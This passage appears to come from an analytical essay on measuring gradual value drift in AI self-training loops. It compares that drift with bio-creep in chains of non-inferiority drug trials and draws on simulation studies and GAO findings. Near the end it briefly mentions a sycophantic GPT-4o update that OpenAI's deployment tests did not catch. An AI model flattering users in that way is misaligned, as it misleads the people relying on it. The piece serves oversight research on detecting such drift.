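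The reported results also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing, as 27.5%, 91.5% and 91.0% in different places. One sentence equates 27.5% with 173 of 189 tasks, which is 91.5%. The researchers also report 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although tasks were supposed to stop once they converged, which happened before cycle 9 on average. These conflicts make it hard to tell how long the loops ran, and so how much drift could have built up.

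Sahoo and colleagues bound the drift by the sum of the absolute changes in quality. Because absolute changes can't cancel, this sum grows in proportion to the number of cycles even when the average change is zero. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, it grows by about 0.8σ per cycle on average. They state that the sum grows with the square root of the number of cycles, but that rule holds for the size of the net change, which the proof doesn't use.

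The choice of baseline still holds because it follows from the arithmetic. The researchers point out its main limit, which is that the index measures distance from bad behaviour if the initial model already behaves badly.

### When some of the change was intended

An index like SAHOO's also goes up when a model improves. A program that used to fail its tests has to change to pass them, and the new version will differ from the original in format and probably in meaning. A value score has a similar problem, because the longer a chain runs, the more deliberate changes separate the latest checkpoint from checkpoint 0. A large total may therefore only be the result of training that worked.

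A fall from 80% to 60% shows that the model's expressed values moved on these prompts, but whether anyone wanted the move needs a separate judgement. Each one-point fall between neighbouring checkpoints might also be wanted or unwanted, but it is so small that the team never has to decide which.

The records can make the decision easier. Suppose the team chose in round 5 to stop the model from correcting trivial slips, such as a wrong weekday in an anecdote, and such slips make up 8% of the prompts. If the team wrote down beforehand that it expected a fall of up to 8 points, at least 12 of the 20 points still need an explanation. Scoring trivial and serious claims separately would show where those points came from. An expectation recorded before training is more convincing than one offered afterwards, when almost any fall can be attributed to a deliberate change.

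People can also read the answers that changed. If checkpoints 0 and 20 answer the same 1,000 prompts and the correction rate falls by 20 percentage points, at least 200 answers that corrected a claim at checkpoint 0 no longer do so at checkpoint 20. By reading a random sample of 50 of these, people could estimate the share of unwanted changes to within about 14 percentage points.

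## Chains of comparison with the last approved version in medicine and AI releases

When an effective drug for a serious illness already exists, giving trial patients a placebo instead is usually unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one, called the comparator. The new drug passes a non-inferiority trial if the results rule out, with reasonable confidence, that it is worse than the comparator by more than a margin set beforehand. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

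The next drug may then be compared with this new one. If an antibiotic cures 80% of patients, its successor might pass with 77%, and the one after that with 74%. Statisticians call this loss over successive trials bio-creep. As with the margins for single rounds, limiting the loss at each step still allows a much larger total loss. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the worst case as approving drugs that work no better than a placebo.

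Without a placebo group, researchers have to infer the new drug's total effect:

new drug versus placebo = new drug versus comparator + comparator versus placebo.

This is the same sum as for per-round changes, but the last term comes from an older trial with different patients. The sum is valid only if the comparator still works as well as it did then, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, consider this assumption questionable. For example, the care given alongside the treatment may have improved since the older trial, or doctors may now diagnose the disease differently.

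### Keeping half of the previous effect

Many trials require the new drug to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. The allowed loss shrinks as the comparator gets weaker, so the effect never reaches zero, but it can still become very small.

Olivas-Martinez and colleagues discuss cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents about 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa, which reduces the infection rate to 0.072 times the rate without it. Trials usually measure such effects on a logarithmic scale, where halving the effect means taking the square root of this ratio. A successor that kept half the effect would therefore allow √0.072, or about 27%, of the infections expected without any drug. If each later drug also kept half of its predecessor's effect, protection would fall quickly.

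| Drug in the chain | Infections prevented |
|---|---|
| Cabotegravir | 92.8% |
| First successor | 73.2% |
| Second successor | about 48% |
| Third successor | about 28% |

For very effective comparators, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues also consider a fixed minimum, such as preventing 30% of infections, because a cheaper or more convenient drug could be useful even if it protects less well. A fixed minimum doesn't move when the comparator changes, so protection can't fall below it unnoticed over a series of trials if they estimate the effects correctly. But a fixed minimum alone would let protection fall from 92.8% to 30% in a single step.

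Medical devices can form similar chains. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep when researchers test new stents or heart valves only against the previous generation. Many of these trials allowed relative margins above 1.5, so a bad outcome could be more than 1.5 times as common with the new device. After three generations at a margin of 1.5, it could be about 3.4 times as common.

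### A simulation of eleven trials in a row

These worst cases assume that every new treatment loses as much as the rules allow. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often bad drugs would be approved. They ran 1,000 chains of trials for each combination of settings. Each chain began with a trial of one drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Every trial had 500 patients in each group and ended after 100, 376 or 500 events, such as deaths.

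The researchers measured a drug's effect by its hazard ratio, here the rate of events on placebo divided by the rate on the drug. The first drug had a ratio of 1.5. The true effects of later drugs came from a bell curve with an average ratio of 1.5, 1.36 or 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.50 on the log scale. A drug passed if it was shown to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. In the main simulations, the comparator was the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. They called a drug ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or lower, and harmful if it was below 1.

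When the comparator's effect stayed constant and new drugs averaged 1.36 or 1.5, at most 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug. The table shows results for the weakest group of new drugs, which averaged 1.17. In the last two columns, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily over the chain.

| Spread of new drugs' effects | Constant effect, 100 events | Constant effect, 500 events | Falling effect, 100 events | Falling effect, 500 events |
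|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.10 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

The figures are the percentages of chains that approved at least one ineffective drug, so the share of approved drugs that were ineffective is lower. At most 1% of chains approved a harmful drug when the effect was constant, and 4.9% when it fell.

### Why bio-creep was rare

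The test was much stricter than its 50% rule suggests. According to the formula that Everson-Stewart and Emerson used, if the first trial estimated the ratio of 1.5 correctly, a new drug in a 500-event trial had to look about as good as the comparator to pass. In a 100-event trial it had to look clearly better, with the event rate about 27% higher on the comparator than on the new drug. Small trials made approval harder because approval required evidence that the new drug was good enough, whereas a small test makes approval easier in a self-training loop that passes every round in which no significant change is found.

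Each time a new drug became the comparator, the formula also added the uncertainty of its trial to that of all the earlier ones. After four replacements, if the comparator's estimated ratio was still 1.5, a new drug in a 500-event trial would have to look about 6% better than the comparator. Leaving out this uncertainty let ineffective drugs through in up to 48% of the chains where the comparator's effect was falling, and harmful drugs in up to 36%.

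A medium spread of true effects was the most dangerous. With a spread of 0.05 and an average of 1.17, only about 12% of new drugs were ineffective. A spread of 0.10 raised that to about 27%, and most of these drugs were only slightly below the limit, so a trial could easily mistake them for effective ones. With a spread of 0.50, about 45% were ineffective, but many were so poor that they failed their trials. Some of the other drugs were far better than the first drug, and once one of these became the comparator, later drugs were held to that higher standard.

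The choice of comparator mattered surprisingly little. In one version, the researchers picked whichever approved drug would give an ineffective new drug the best chance of passing. With an average ratio of 1.17 and a spread of 0.10, ineffective drugs passed in 6.0% of chains, the same as when the comparator was the drug with the highest estimated effect. A weak comparator is easier to match, but its estimated effect also tends to be low, which narrows the margin.

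### When the comparator stops working as well

To break the constancy assumption, Everson-Stewart and Emerson supposed that the drugs worked only in some patients, whose share fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. This might happen if people who already had a drug that worked for them stopped volunteering. By the last trial, the comparator's average effect among participants was less than half of what it had been. A useless drug therefore appeared only slightly worse than the comparator, but the calculation still used the comparator's old effect.

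Larger trials helped less here because they made the measured difference more precise, but that difference was still added to an outdated number. When the share instead varied at random around 77%, more events gave better protection. In the worst setting, ineffective drugs were approved in 13.3% of chains with 100 events and 3.5% with 500.

In a setting with a falling share, the researchers examined the 19 chains out of 1,000 that approved an ineffective drug. None did so before the fifth trial, and half first did so in the ninth trial or later. Their first trials also tended to be unusually lucky, putting the original drug's ratio at about 1.93 on average, compared with 1.74 in the other chains and a true value of about 1.5. That error carried into every later estimate, just as an error in checkpoint 0's score affects every total measured from it.

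A team tracking a model's values can avoid this problem more easily than a drug developer can, because it can retest the saved checkpoint 0 under current conditions. If it instead adds up old differences after changing the judge or the kind of prompt, it makes the same mistake as someone who assumes that a drug's previously measured effect holds for a new group of patients.

### New drugs that start from the current standard

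In most of these simulations, new drugs came from the same pool throughout. A weak comparator did not make the next candidate more likely to be weak, so the comparator's effect went up and down instead of falling steadily. This assumption can be reasonable because real drugs often come from separate companies and chemical compounds, although some are modified versions of existing drugs.

In a continuing self-training loop, each checkpoint starts from its predecessor and inherits its changes. Everson-Stewart and Emerson came closest to this when they centred the new drugs on the current comparator or slightly below it. Suppose new drugs are on average 0.10 worse than the comparator on the log scale, with a spread of 0.05. If m is a fixed average and e is random variation, the two versions are:

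- Separate drugs: new effect = m + e.
- Drugs based on the comparator: new effect = comparator's effect − 0.10 + e.

The second equation is the drift model of the earlier sections, with μ = −0.10. Under this model, the share of chains with an ineffective drug rose from 0% to 23%, even with the correct statistical method. Ignoring the uncertainty about the comparator as well raised the share to 44%. With a spread of 0.50, though, basing new drugs on the comparator reduced bio-creep, because large improvements could also build on one another.

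The researchers tested inheritance only in chains where the share of patients who could benefit was also falling, with 100 events per trial, so the simulation doesn't show what inheritance would do by itself. But that fall was the same in both versions, so the changing pool of drugs caused the increase from 0% to 23%. A team whose loop has a steady drift therefore shouldn't be reassured by the general finding that bio-creep is rare.

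Tests of shorter treatments resemble a self-training loop more closely than tests of separate drugs do. Suppose a trial finds eight weeks of an antibiotic non-inferior to ten, and the next trial compares six weeks with eight. Each step shortens the treatment, so losses are less likely to cancel. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this chain by testing all the durations in one trial and estimating how the cure rate changes with duration. A team could similarly test checkpoints 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 together on the same prompts.

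### A stricter definition of a bad approval

In *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) found, less reassuringly, that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs may be great even when the comparator's effect stays constant. Their conclusion differs from that of the earlier simulation partly because they considered cases in which a new drug harms patients if it loses too much of the comparator's effect, even if it is still better than nothing. An antibiotic for pneumonia is one example, because patients who take a weaker drug miss out on a better one.

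Everson-Stewart and Emerson would not have called a drug with a hazard ratio of 1.15 ineffective, since the ratio is above 1.10. But on the log scale, it keeps only about a third of the effect of a drug with a ratio of 1.5. Similarly, a correction rate of 60% for false claims is much better than 0%, but if checkpoint 0 corrected 80%, the model has lost a quarter of those corrections.

Odem-Davis and Fleming identified three causes that trial designers can change: the choice of comparator, the margin, and bias in the estimate of the comparator's effect. They recommend the best available treatment as the comparator, and margins that allow for uncertainty and bias in its estimated effect. Their finding on comparators doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier simulation, in which the choice made little difference to how often drugs with almost no effect were approved. A weaker comparator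 can still make it easier to approve drugs that have some effect but are clearly worse than the best one.

Poor adherence also makes it easier for a worse drug to pass, because the two groups' results become more alike when patients in both groups skip their treatment or switch to the other one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch groups, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A judge that often marks answers wrongly would similarly shrink the measured difference between two checkpoints, and could help a worse one pass an equivalence test.

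### What real approvals and trials show

GAO looked for bio-creep in applications for new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2002 and 2009. Of the 175 applications it reviewed, 43 included evidence from at least one non-inferiority trial, and about half of these were for antimicrobial drugs. FDA approved 18 of the 43 based on these trials and another 11 based on other evidence. It turned down the other 14. In trials that compared success rates, the margins were mostly between 5 and 20 percentage points, and most often 10.

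GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. FDA had reviewed nearly all the comparators and judged them appropriate, although some had been approved after comparisons with another drug. Officials also told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the old comparator unless the new drug proved superior. Under this practice, a slightly worse drug could enter the market without lowering the standard for the next one.

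The finding is limited because GAO examined the design of the trials and did not measure the drugs' effects against a placebo. GAO notes that without a placebo group, nobody can determine whether bio-creep has occurred. It also didn't assess whether the margins FDA accepted were appropriate.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, measured a related risk using the margins of 174 registered or published trials. They simulated each trial 10,000 times to estimate how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the comparator, by any amount. The result depended heavily on how many new treatments were worse to begin with.

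| Truly worse before the trial | Truly worse among those that passed, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The researchers focused on the assumption in the middle row, under which a treatment that passed the typical trial had a 56% chance of being worse. Margins were stricter where mistakes would be fatal, and the chance was 41% for trials that measured deaths. It was 40% for cancer trials and 63% for trials in psychiatry and diabetes.

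But the middle row may be too pessimistic. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews of actual non-inferiority trials, one of them their own, in which new treatments were on average about as good as their comparators. That fits the first row better. Treatments that pass would then be better than their comparators more often than worse, which gives no reason to expect a steady decline across medicine. A decline in one field could still be missed in an average over all fields.

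For self-training, the equivalent number would be the share of new checkpoints that are worse on the tracked value. If a judge's preference pushes that value down in every round, the share could be close to 100%, and selection can't help much when there are hardly any better checkpoints to choose from.

### Which of medicine's protections a loop could copy

Suppose a team let a checkpoint replace its predecessor only if its measured value score was at least as high. With a steady loss of one point per round and the usual standard error of 1.8 points, about 29% of new checkpoints would still pass by luck if the team retested both models every time. The rule would slow the loop down, but the model would still lose about 20 points over 20 accepted checkpoints.

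Reusing stored scores makes the same rule much stricter. A checkpoint that passed by luck has a high score on file, and its successor must match that score. The score on file can never fall, so a checkpoint with a true loss of 20 points could pass only if the measurement error were extremely large. But the loop would soon reject almost every new checkpoint, including some that had improved at mathematics.

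As another protection, *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator. The equivalent for a self-training loop would be a limit on the total change from checkpoint 0. This is easier for AI teams than for drug researchers, because retesting an old checkpoint harms no patients, while giving people a placebo or an outdated drug might.

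### Comparisons between AI releases

Published comparisons of AI models often use recent releases as the baseline. As described earlier, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor and Claude Opus 5 with three other recent models. Comparing with several recent models helps, but the baseline still moves. Suppose a company releases ten models, each one point worse than the last on some value, and compares each with the three before it. It never sees a difference larger than three points, although the tenth model is nine points worse than the first. A statement that a new model's rate is comparable to its predecessor's also needs a margin, so that readers can tell how large an increase would have been too much.

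A chain of releases can carry changes forward less reliably than a self-training loop, because a company may train a new model from scratch on different data. Such a model is more like a drug from a separate source. But a new model can inherit the previous model's changes if it starts from that model's weights or learns from its answers.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier had a different problem, because none of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked the behaviour that changed. Drug trials can have a similar gap when they use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure used in place of the outcome patients care about. Of the 18 approvals that GAO examined, 12 relied on at least one such trial. Each diabetes drug in a chain could match the one before it on blood sugar but protect patients' eyes and kidneys less.

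Withdrawing a single bad update, as OpenAI did, is fairly simple. Correcting a slow decline would be harder, because the last model with acceptable behaviour could be several releases old, and returning to it would mean giving up every improvement since.
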